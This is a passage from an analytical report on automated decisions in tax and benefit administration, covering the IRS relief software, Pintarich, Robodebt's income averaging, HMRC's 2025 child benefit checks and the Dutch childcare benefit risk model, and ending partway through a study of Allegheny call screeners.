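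The IRS employee who handles this request may use the Reasonable Cause Assistant, a program that leads staff through questions about the taxpayer's situation and recommends whether to grant relief. For the gardener, the obvious questions are when she was in hospital, how ill she was and how soon she filed afterwards. The program is meant to help employees treat the same circumstances consistently. But her circumstances may not fit any of its categories, and the employee may trust the recommendation anyway.

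There is little solid evidence about its accuracy. *What Does It Take To Get Reasonable Cause Around Here?* (Hamilton, 2016), an accountant's blog post, reports that the inspector general, TIGTA, found the program inaccurate 89% of the time in 2012. The post does not explain which cases TIGTA tested or what it counted as an error. It also does not state how often employees overrode the program, so readers cannot tell how many taxpayers received a wrong answer.

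Staff make mistakes without the program too. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990) found that the IRS had correctly granted 91% of the penalty relief it gave, and that 29% of all relief was necessary only because the IRS had charged the penalty in error. The audit covered only relief the IRS granted, so it does not show how many good excuses the IRS refused. TIGTA (2015) examined relief from a different penalty, for inaccurate returns. Of 29 cancellations sampled from large-scale projects, 20 were inappropriate, compared with five of 71 cancellations by examiners.

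The program is still in use, according to the IRS's replies in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Civil Penalty Administration*. After focus groups with tax professionals in 2024, the IRS began revising its categories and the factors that staff consider, and it expects the changes to favour taxpayers. This suggests the old categories left out some real excuses.

The IRS also reports that it calculates penalties correctly 98% of the time. The Taxpayer Advocate objects that this figure leaves out penalties the IRS later cancels. A penalty for filing eight weeks late can be calculated correctly and still be wrong because the taxpayer was in hospital. If an IRS employee refuses relief, an IRS manual requires a letter that fully explains the decision and how to appeal.

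### Forgiving a first lapse

A US taxpayer who files late because of a hospital stay may not need to send proof of it. Around 2001, the IRS introduced first-time abatement, which cancels certain penalties for people who normally file and pay on time. The IRS can check a taxpayer's history in its own records, so no one has to judge an excuse.

But the IRS required people to request this relief. The American journal The Tax Adviser (2013) cites a 2012 TIGTA finding that few of those who qualified asked for it. If software can check a taxpayer's history, it can also apply the relief without a request. The British points system does this by treating the first missed return as a warning, whether or not the taxpayer replies.

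The Taxpayer Advocate asked the IRS to extend first-time abatement to every penalty that its computers charge automatically, including the one for paying too little tax during the year. The IRS charged individuals, estates and trusts over 14 million of these underpayment penalties in fiscal year 2023, and cancelled 179,109. It refused to extend the abatement, arguing that the underpayment penalty works like interest on money the government received late. This distinction is reasonable, because a taxpayer who pays late has had the use of the money even if it is her first time, while a late return from someone who owes nothing costs the state very little.

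### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

Australia charges interest on late tax. An official can cancel it, for example if the taxpayer did not cause the delay and did what she reasonably could to limit its effects. This ground would suit someone who had been in hospital. But a letter granting the relief may not be binding, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows.

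Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) to cancel all the interest. An official discussed payment with Pintarich, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated 8 December 2014, stated that the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

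All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum settled the whole debt, but two still decided for the ATO. In their view, a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He did not think he had the power to cancel so much, although he had it. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but considered the facts unusual and unlikely to recur often.

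Justice Kerr disagreed. He argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when software makes more and more decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. An official who dictates a letter and signs it unread has still made a decision, and Kerr saw no difference when a template supplies the wrong words. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, and worried that the bank had lent money in reliance on a letter that now had no effect.

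Kerr has the better argument about who should bear the loss. The ATO chose the template and could have checked the letter, while Pintarich could not know what the official was thinking. A court could still protect the public from losing hundreds of thousands of dollars to a typing mistake, as the majority's rule does, by letting the ATO correct obvious errors before anyone has relied on them. Pintarich's lawyers also argued that the letter was a binding contract, or that the ATO could not go back on its promise after he had acted on it, but they raised these points too late and the court did not rule on them.

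Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes* concluded that taxpayers may not always be able to rely on what the ATO writes to them. A cautious taxpayer could ask the official to confirm that someone has considered the request for relief and granted it. The judgment also raises doubt about decisions that no official thinks about. Kerr noted that some Australian laws expressly let a computer decide. Where a law does not, the majority's test is hard to satisfy, though the majority accepted that the test might not fit every kind of case.

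The tax authority won both the British and Australian cases, although the rulings treated the lack of an officer's involvement differently. Marano had to accept computer-generated notices even though HMRC could not show that an officer had been involved. Pintarich, however, could not rely on a computer-generated letter because an officer had not made up his mind.

### Director penalty notices

The ATO's use of automation came up again in November 2026 over director penalty notices, which let it recover certain unpaid company taxes and pension contributions from directors personally. Santhebennur (2026), in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*, reports that the ATO issued more than 84,000 of these notices in the financial year 2024-25, or about 230 a day. A tax specialist had questioned how it could send so many. The ATO said that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or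 determine what a taxpayer owes. Jeremy Hirschhorn, a senior ATO official, had told a parliamentary committee that it had used "what would be described as AI for decades", but separately from its data matching.

The denial leaves open whether a person looked at each case, since an ordinary program could print the notices. For a director, it matters more whether someone checked the notice than what kind of software produced it. Australian law also gives a defence to directors who, because of illness, did not take part in running the company and could not reasonably have been expected to. A program that reads company debts has no information about a director's illness.

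### Penalising first or asking first

The IRS gives practical reasons for charging penalties before considering excuses. When a return arrives late with tax unpaid, IRS computers can calculate the penalty automatically, but an excuse depends on facts that only the taxpayer has. Reviewing every possible excuse first would delay the processing of returns and refunds. Automatic penalties also treat everyone who is late alike, rather than penalising only the people the IRS happens to audit.

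But for late reports about foreign trusts and gifts, the IRS now reads any explanation attached to the form before it charges a penalty. This change was easy to make because the forms arrive on paper and staff already handle them. The Taxpayer Advocate suggested adding a box to ordinary returns that people could tick if they had attached an explanation, and the IRS said it would continue to consider the idea. Like the German free-text field, a ticked box could send the case to an official before the computer charges a penalty.

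The box would help people who can explain themselves much more than people who don't open their post. Suppose 200 people who file late have a good excuse, and half of them would tell the authority about it. If the authority charges £100 first and hears appeals later, the 100 who say nothing will pay despite their good excuse. If it asks first and fines everyone who doesn't answer, the same 100 people will pay, unless more of them reply because a question feels less frightening than a bill.

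Forgiving a first late return does help them. If 900 of the 1,000 are late for the first time, and this share is the same in every group, only 10 people with a good excuse still pay a fine. The authority also forgives 720 people who had no excuse, giving up £72,000 in fines. Some of them may take the next deadline less seriously, although they would then be fined for missing it.

The example's weakness is its assumption that first lapses are spread evenly. A broken hip heals, but someone with a long mental illness may miss five deadlines, and forgiving the first does little for her. For people who owe nothing, Tax Policy Associates wants to restore the law as it was before 2011, at a cost of less than £6 million a year. It argues that this would strengthen the incentive to file, because filing would cancel the penalties. But Andrea would still have had to file, which she had been unable to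 do.

HMRC could refer such cases to staff before the debt grows. Software can easily find accounts with several years of unanswered penalties and no history of tax due, and this pattern suggests that another letter will not help. A former tax collector who commented on the article remembers that someone used to visit people before enforcement began, and could often sort out the problem for those who owed nothing.

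## Information requests that shifted the burden of proof: Robodebt and British child benefit

Asking people for an explanation before charging them helps only if they can answer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's 2025 checks on child benefit, many people could not answer, or could answer only after they had lost money. Both cases concern benefits rather than tax assessments, but the Australian government calculated the debts from income tax records, and HMRC, the British tax authority, ran the child benefit checks. In both countries, officials treated a mismatch in the data as grounds for doubting a payment and left the recipient to prove entitlement to it. This shifted the burden of proof to the recipient, although it normally falls on an authority that wants its money back. Whoever bears the burden must establish the facts and loses if they remain unclear.

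### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Robodebt is the common name for the Income Compliance Program. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian benefits, it began as a pilot in early 2015 and continued under several names until late 2019. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid because they had declared too little of their pay. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the Australian Taxation Office supplied pay for the whole year. If the yearly figure didn't match the pay a person had declared and nobody had explained the difference, the agency could divide the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and treat the result as the person's income in each one.

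Suppose a cook earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights at a hotel that opens for half the year. He has no work in the other 13, so he claims a benefit and truthfully declares no income. Averaging his A$26,000 over the year attributes A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

Suppose his benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (these rules are invented). With no income he should get A$500, but an apparent income of A$1,000 would reduce that to A$50. The agency concludes that it overpaid him by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills him for A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

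A second cook earns the same wages, but she earns them in the fortnights when she claims the benefit, and she hides them all. Her yearly total is also A$26,000, so averaging gives her the same debt of A$5,850, but she should repay A$6,500. Nobody can use the yearly figure to tell the two cooks apart, because it doesn't show when each of them worked.

Averaging does little harm to someone with the same pay all year. But many people who don't work standard full-time hours lack a steady income, according to an article on Austaxpolicy whose author wrote an expert report for the royal commission on Robodebt. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People who move in and out of work are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year, so the method was least reliable for the people the agency used it on.

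### The question that employers used to answer

The Department of Human Services (DHS), as the agency was then called, had compared benefit records with tax data for years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), in a passage reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), describes the older procedure. Each year DHS picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay information. DHS could raise a debt only after that. In the first cook's case, the hotel's payroll would have shown no wages in the 13 fortnights on benefit, and the officer could have closed the file.

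Under Robodebt, DHS treated the tax data as the primary source of information about earnings, and recipients had to account for any difference themselves. Two later versions of the scheme were called Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income, which roughly describes what recipients were asked to do. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme covered overpayments going back to the financial year 2010-11. Someone asked in December 2016 about their income in July 2010 would have needed payslips more than six years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people trying to obtain old payslips and bank statements to disprove a debt that the system had already generated.

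If the cook did not reply, the difference stayed unexplained and the agency could use averaging. In South Africa, a draft assessment also stands if the taxpayer does not reply, but that draft contains figures that an employer or bank has reported. No employer had reported that the cook earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when the hotel was shut.

Replying to a request for information did not always help. A Senate committee report, reproduced in barnoldlaw (2022), quotes a worker whose employer could call staff in at the last minute. The worker never knew what the next pay would be, and the benefit office said to guess. The worker ended up with a large debt, and sending in some payslips "didn't change a thing".

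The government introduced the scheme as a budget measure to recover money it believed people owed. The idea had some merit, since overpayments do happen, 20,000 reviews a year could miss many of them, and the recipient usually knows better than an official when he worked. But he may not be able to prove it years later, while DHS could require the employer to produce payroll records. Dropping the employer enquiry saved staff time only because it shifted the work to the recipient, who had fewer records and no power to demand them. The financial case was also weak. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists the "unreality of its projected savings" among the scheme's economic costs.

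### What the courts and the royal commission found

In a legal challenge brought by Deanna Amato, Justice Davies ordered, with both sides' consent, that averaged fortnightly income alone was not enough to establish a debt. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis.

In the class action that followed, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for such debts. It had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each, partly through private debt collectors. By then it had withdrawn the debts and promised refunds, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

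The court's declaration covered decisions that relied solely on averaging, as Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* explains. The agency could therefore still use tax data to pick out cases worth checking, as it had before 2015, but it was wrong to treat the data that prompted an enquiry as proof of a debt.

Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, delivered her report and its 57 recommendations in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She had expected to find out how this method became part of a government scheme, but was startled by the many other ways in which Robodebt failed the public interest.

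Evidence from the commission reopened the class action, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement to replace the 2021 one. The judgment's summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The additional settlement was A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds all the debts it had unlawfully asserted.

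### Travel records without the payroll check

Britain pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of whom must live in the country to receive it. HMRC may process a claim for a newborn and then have no contact with the parents until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families with travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

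The data came mainly from details airlines send before departure, so they included people who cancelled or missed their flight. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records could not determine where someone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office picked out those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked their records in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped about 12% of the cases because they found evidence of continuing work in Britain. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 claims, suspended the payments and asked for proof of residence. It found 61% of these claims ineligible and estimated that it had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments.

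In August 2025, HMRC extended the checks but moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. It told the National Audit Office that this was mainly because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that the purpose was to streamline the operation. The two explanations can both be true, but the first is more troubling because HMRC removed a safeguard from the start of the process when it had less experienced staff to catch mistakes.

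The Home Office data also now covered possible absences over five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the checks had begun.

If a mother in Belfast flies to Málaga for a week, returns through Dublin and takes the bus home, the travel data show her leaving the United Kingdom but not coming back. HMRC stops her child benefit and writes to her, giving her a month to prove that she still lives in Belfast. Because she flew to a country in the European Economic Area, she has to fill in a 14-page form with 73 questions, including some about her nationality and her partner's job. The pilot had 14 questions. She also has to send tickets for both journeys, bank statements, a letter from her child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. If she doesn't reply, HMRC ends her benefit.

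HMRC opened 23,794 of these enquiries between August and October. It maintains that it did not automate any of the decisions, because staff suspended the payments manually and read the evidence before deciding on eligibility. A human was therefore in the loop for every suspension, but was acting on a travel record without the payroll check that might have shown the parent at work in Britain.

### How many families were entitled

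HMRC's latest figures are in a letter from Marks (2026) to the committee, dated 2 September. They are rounded, so the columns do not always add up exactly.

| Status of the enquiries | Oct 2025 | Dec 2025 | Feb 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 2,500 | 12,800 | 13,700 | 14,400 |
| Ineligible | 600 | 1,000 | 9,600 | 9,300 |
| Still open | 20,800 | 10,000 | 500 | 100 |

About 61% of the closed cases therefore concerned families who were entitled to the money. In January, Marks gave MPs a higher figure, saying that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 claimants, or 71%, as eligible. HMRC later found data recording errors, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), and its corrected count for December is more than 4,000 lower.

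The number of ineligible claims depends heavily on how HMRC treated people who didn't reply. In January and February it closed about 9,500 cases and found 8,600 of them ineligible. Marks had told the committee that the people in the cases then still open had not responded to calls or letters, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Most of the 9,300 ineligible claims therefore probably belonged to people who never answered. Many will have moved abroad, since a family in Spain is unlikely to reply to a letter sent to its old flat in Leeds. But someone who had moved within Leeds might have missed the letter too, and the count has already fallen by about 300 since March as HMRC reconsidered cases at people's request.

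After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The National Audit Office thinks this probably made eligibility easier to confirm, so some of the 14,400 may not have been entitled to child benefit.

When HMRC ran a simplified version of the missing payroll check that autumn, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, 22% of all those it had suspended. It had asked these parents to prove something that its own records already indicated. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people under enquiry (90%) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, estimated that the pilot had looked at only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few for anyone to notice the problem with the Irish border.

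An internal audit commissioned by HMRC found in December 2025 that no senior official had been responsible for the whole exercise. Staff had decided at a workshop in May to move the payroll check without formally assessing the risks, and nobody had consulted HMRC's customer service specialists about the letters. The National Audit Office concluded in June 2026 that HMRC had suspended payments to more eligible claimants than it needed to. It wanted HMRC to keep using travel data, which had exposed a real source of loss, but recommended planning from the start how eligible people can prove their case. HMRC has accepted all the recommendations. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further inquiry, with written evidence due by 3 July.

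### When silence is evidence

An authority that refuses everyone who doesn't reply assumes that people with a good case would have answered. In a hypothetical group of 100 suspicious claims, 60 are valid and nobody with an invalid claim replies. If 57 of the 60 people with valid claims answer, the authority refuses 43 claims, three of them wrongly. If the request is so hard that only 30 of them answer, it refuses 70 claims, 30 of them wrongly. In either case, an official would see only that the person hadn't replied. A fair request therefore has to remove the innocent reasons for not answering, and it should not cost people money before they have had a chance to answer.

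A specific question removes one of those reasons. The dispute with the cook was about 13 particular fortnights. If the agency had only asked him to confirm that he had earned A$26,000 that year, he could have said yes without settling the dispute. HMRC's specific doubt was whether the mother in Belfast had come home, but it sent her 73 questions. It asked for more because some people who move to Europe keep their child benefit under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, and HMRC needed more facts to identify them. But it sent the long form to everyone it had flagged after a trip to Europe. Since March 2026 it has sent everyone a shorter form first, and it sends the long one only if the reply suggests that the agreement may apply.

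The person also has to be able to prove the answer. Robodebt failed badly here because an honest worker could easily have thrown away a payslip from 2010. Most of the evidence HMRC wanted was recent, but it included tickets showing when people had left and returned, which a parent who had cancelled her trip could not supply. An authority should look for the answer in its own records first, then ask whoever has the best evidence. The cook's employer had that evidence, as did HMRC itself for 5,327 of the parents. The problem could return because HMRC is considering a longer period for identifying people who have left. It promises safeguards, such as not opening an enquiry if the absence came before the child benefit award.

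How much time people need to reply depends on what the authority asks for. A month is plenty for a bank statement but may not be enough for a letter from a school, particularly if the request arrives in August, when the school is closed. HMRC added four weeks to the time allowed in the autumn and no longer asks for letters from schools or doctors. With Robodebt, the government caused much of the delay. An agency that waits six years to raise a question should expect people to need longer to find the answer.

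HMRC's decision to stop payments before anyone had answered is harder to defend, though HMRC had several arguments for it. It already stopped payments this way in similar small checks, and most of the claims in the pilot had turned out to be ineligible. It expected eligible parents to face only a small administrative burden, and the alternative was to make every family reconfirm its claim periodically. HMRC also argued in an internal document that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. This argument has some force, because a parent who never got the letter will still notice that the money is missing.

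But waiting another four weeks before stopping payments would have cost little. Child benefit for a first child is £27.05 a week in 2026-27. If each claimant had one child, paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for those four weeks would have cost about £1 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved. On the same assumption, stopping payments immediately withheld about £1.6 million over four weeks from the 14,400 families who were entitled to it. HMRC later backdated their payments, but that was too late for any family that needed the money for that week's food. By April 2026, HMRC had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each.

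HMRC now gives people a month to answer before it suspends payments. If they don't reply, it stops the payments and waits another month before making a final decision. A missed payment still serves as a warning, but mostly to people who haven't replied. Australia had even less reason to hurry, because the government had paid the disputed benefits years earlier and a few more months of enquiry would not have increased the loss. Instead, it pursued people for repayment and added a penalty if they paid late.

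Finally, someone has to read the reply. The Australian worker's payslips made no difference, and much the same could happen at the IRS if software summarises a taxpayer's letter and leaves out her explanation. HMRC did better. Its staff assessed the evidence and, from late October, could resolve a case by phone. But they were handling far more enquiries than the process was ready for. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had a problem, yet in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. By February it had taken over 22,500 calls about the checks. It still cannot calculate how long, on average, eligible parents waited to get their payments back.

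When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, and a separate team reviewed how staff handled each one. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and in almost half of the closed cases the claimant was ineligible. That is a higher share than in 2025, which HMRC attributes to the restored payroll check and better selection. The share may still change considerably as the other cases close. In the first round it rose from 8% in December to 41% two months later, once HMRC had dealt with the people who had not replied.

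## Whether human review corrects errors: the Dutch childcare benefit cases and the experiments

Like HMRC's staff, Dutch benefit officials decided cases by hand, but a risk model selected the cases they reviewed. From 2013 to 2019 they reviewed about 93,000 applications for childcare and rent benefits, and reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. The childcare cases became part of a national scandal, even though officials had made the decisions.

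### How the model picked applications

Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays these benefits, was then part of the Dutch tax authority. It pays childcare benefit in advance to parents who work, and the parents pay the rest of the childcare bill. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), the finance ministry's letter to parliament of 26 November, explains how the model worked. Before each monthly payment, it scored every draft award from 0 to 1 for the risk of a mistake. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials received only the applications with the highest scores, and the agency set the number according to how many reviewers were free, so an application's chance of review depended on staffing as well as on what the parent had written.

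The agency's employees trained the model on applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model linked those outcomes to facts such as income, benefit debts, the number of children, and the distance between home and nursery. Parents who paid only a small share of the childcare bill often got a higher score. Parents without Dutch nationality often did too, until the agency dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. The Dutch data protection authority later found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

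Members of parliament asked for this explanation after Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model. Amnesty calls a seemingly neutral feature a "proxy" if it correlates with a protected one such as nationality. The model also had an indicator of this kind, the number of years since a person's citizen service number became active, which the agency used to tell how long someone had been in the country. Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in April 2022, compares the parents whom officials reviewed with everyone who received childcare benefit.

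| Childcare benefit, 2015 to 2019 | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median age of the service number | 2 years | 28 years |

Part of this pattern comes from the benefit itself, since parents on low incomes receive the largest payments and can build up the largest debts. The ministry also argued that nobody reached the top of the list because of one indicator, since the selected group differed from other recipients on many indicators. That may be true of most people in the group but not necessarily all, because someone whose other indicators put her just below the cut-off could have crossed it because of her nationality.

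### What the reviewers knew

Reviewers didn't know an application's score or why it had reached them. This should have given some protection against automation bias, because officials can't defer to a score they can't see. But the agency's system listed these cases under the heading "high risk", so reviewers may have guessed that something was wrong.

Withholding the reason also prevented reviewers from asking about whatever had looked odd. If the model had flagged an application because the nursery was 12 kilometres from the mother's home, one phone call could have established that she worked next door to it. Instead, the reviewer checked the application against the legal conditions, such as the hours she worked, her payments to the nursery and the nursery's registration. A second *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, dated 8 December 2021, adds that reviewers decided for themselves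 whether to ask for a few documents or for full proof covering a longer period.

They could then leave the benefit as it was, raise it, reduce it or stop it. Meanwhile, new applicants waited for their first payment, sometimes for several months. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the agency wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send their papers or when it failed to record them properly.

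The best evidence on these requests comes from Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), for which agency staff reviewed 2,400 old files. The sample included 100 childcare cases in which the model had selected the application and an official had then stopped the benefit. Officials had asked for information in 92 of them. In 88 of those cases the parent sent no reply or an incomplete one, and the agency sent a reminder in only six. The law required the agency to send a reminder and set a further deadline before stopping the benefit. In some of its procedures the agency sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time.

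Of the same 100 parents, 30 objected or asked for a revision, and 21 succeeded at least in part. An official had handled every file, but in most of them the result seems to have depended on whether the parent had answered a letter completely.

### From a small fault to full repayment

A parent who did answer could still lose the entire benefit. Until October 2019, officials applied the law so strictly that one missing document, or a small unpaid part of the parent's own share of the childcare costs, could invalidate the whole application. The agency then stopped the benefit, reclaimed what it had paid, or both.

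Suppose a cleaner in Rotterdam has a childcare bill of €12,000 for the year (the figures are invented). The benefit covers €11,000, and she pays only €900 of the remaining €1,000. If the agency reduced her benefit in proportion to the unpaid costs, she would have to repay about €92. Under the strict reading of the law, she has to repay all €11,000. The official who finds the missing €100 has made no factual mistake, and a second official would find the same gap.

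Officials could then label a debtor as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and for some periods they applied the label automatically to debts above a certain amount. According to Dienst Toeslagen, 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model had selected received this label, or about 12%, compared with under 1% of the rent cases. The agency could refuse a personal payment plan to anyone with the label. The Ministerie van Financiën accepts that officials often applied it without enough grounds, and that families could fall below the subsistence minimum as a result.

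The reviews also affected later selections, because the agency retrained the model on their outcomes. If an official had stopped the cleaner's benefit over €100, or over a payslip that the agency had lost, her file could become an example of an incorrect application. The model would then rate people like her as riskier. The agency also reviewed some randomly chosen applications and added them to the training data, which would normally correct such a drift. But if officials applied the same strict reading to the random cases, these also trained the model to rate such people as riskier.

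### How much of the harm came from the model

The agency's 2024 study examined whether officials treated people harshly because the model had selected them. For childcare benefit, it compared 600 files selected by the model with 600 that another check had selected only because the benefit was large. Officials followed much the same steps in both groups. They telephoned the parent or a third party in 96 of the model's files and 77 of the others. Where a parent had not fully replied, they sent a reminder in 71 of the 221 cases selected by the model and 14 of the 197 others.

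Almost the same number of parents in each group were also later recognised as victims, 146 of 500 in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the other. These counts exclude files that the researchers chose because the parent was a recognised victim. Dienst Toeslagen concluded that it had found no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. However, officials marked people from the model's group for "deviating treatment" more often (233 times, against 186 in the other group), which sent every later change to their benefit to manual review.

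This is fairly good evidence that the harshness came from the rules and working methods, which were the same no matter how a case arrived. It is not evidence that the decisions were right. The agency studied itself, although two outside professors checked the design, and its staff recorded the steps in each file without deciding the case again. The comparison group for rent benefit also turned out to be unsuitable.

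The model determined who faced those rules. It repeatedly sent officials the cases of single parents with low incomes, who had the largest benefits to lose. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 found that its indicators lacked statistical relevance and that nobody had corrected for bias. Even a perfect model would have flagged the cleaner in Rotterdam, because her application was wrong under the strict reading.

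The scandal also extended well beyond this model. Between 2013 and 2019, a separate team investigated childcare providers suspected of helping parents misuse benefits, and officials then reviewed the parents who used those providers. The ministry maintains that the model played no part in this. Counting every victim as a victim of the algorithm would therefore be a mistake.

### The families and their compensation

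According to a press report republished by the AI Incident Database, tens of thousands of families were pushed into poverty and more than a thousand children went into foster care. The model selected just over 80,000 people for one benefit or the other, and by January 2024 about 5,500 of them had been officially recognised as victims of the childcare scandal.

Since 2020, a recovery organisation known by its Dutch initials, UHT, has assessed claims for compensation. This work was still under way in 2026. The Dutch government's algorithm register, which cites the January 2026 version of the recovery act, describes software that UHT uses to identify people who may be owed money or help. Staff check the files by hand if someone falls into a special category. In December 2024, it was still undecided whether people should receive something merely because the unlawful model had selected them.

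Deciding who qualifies for compensation has also been difficult. NL Times' *Admin blunder* reports, citing the newspaper NRC, that thousands of parents may have received compensation they were not entitled to. They had told UHT that the agency stopped their benefit without first sending a reminder. Any one of these claims could be mistaken, but the sampled files help explain why UHT would believe it.

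### Green's case against relying on oversight

The Dutch agency still regards human review as a safeguard. In its 2024 study, it insists that officials must always assess by hand any application that a model selects, as they did throughout the scandal. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments generally trust this safeguard far more than the evidence justifies.

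Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and related documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can notice and correct software's mistakes.

A ban on solely automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, is the weakest of these because an authority can escape it by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials must do more under a rule that requires discretion, but Green cites a long line of research on automation bias. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software gave no alert, as when a tax official passes a false return that the risk filter didn't flag. They make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when an official refuses a valid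 deduction because the filter flagged it.

When people override software, they often do so in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail. But police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

Meaningful involvement usually means that reviewers can override the software, understand it, and consider everything else relevant. Green finds little support for the claim that these conditions are enough. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Even people who don't simply defer to a score give more weight to whatever it measures. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) adds that learned models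 are hard to oversee because their outputs don't correspond to human reasoning.

Green concludes that these policies can do harm. An agency can defend a poor model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. He would instead require the agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve that justification.

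The Dutch cases fit this argument's point about responsibility, because front-line officials took the decisions while others chose the model, the strict reading and the reminder procedure. They fit its point about automation bias less well, since the reviewers never saw a score to defer to. Much of Green's evidence on bad overrides also comes from predictions of what someone will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, but whether the cleaner paid €900 or €1,000 is a fact about the past that an official can check. His proposal still holds even if review sometimes works, because it requires only that an agency test its reviewers before relying on them.

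### Call screeners and a faulty score

An accident in the American county of Allegheny, which includes Pittsburgh, provided such a test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, software gave them a score from 1 to 20 based on official records. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

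A technical fault, discovered later, had fed the software wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. The researchers recalculated the scores so they could compare the score each worker saw with the one she should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the worker had a real choice.

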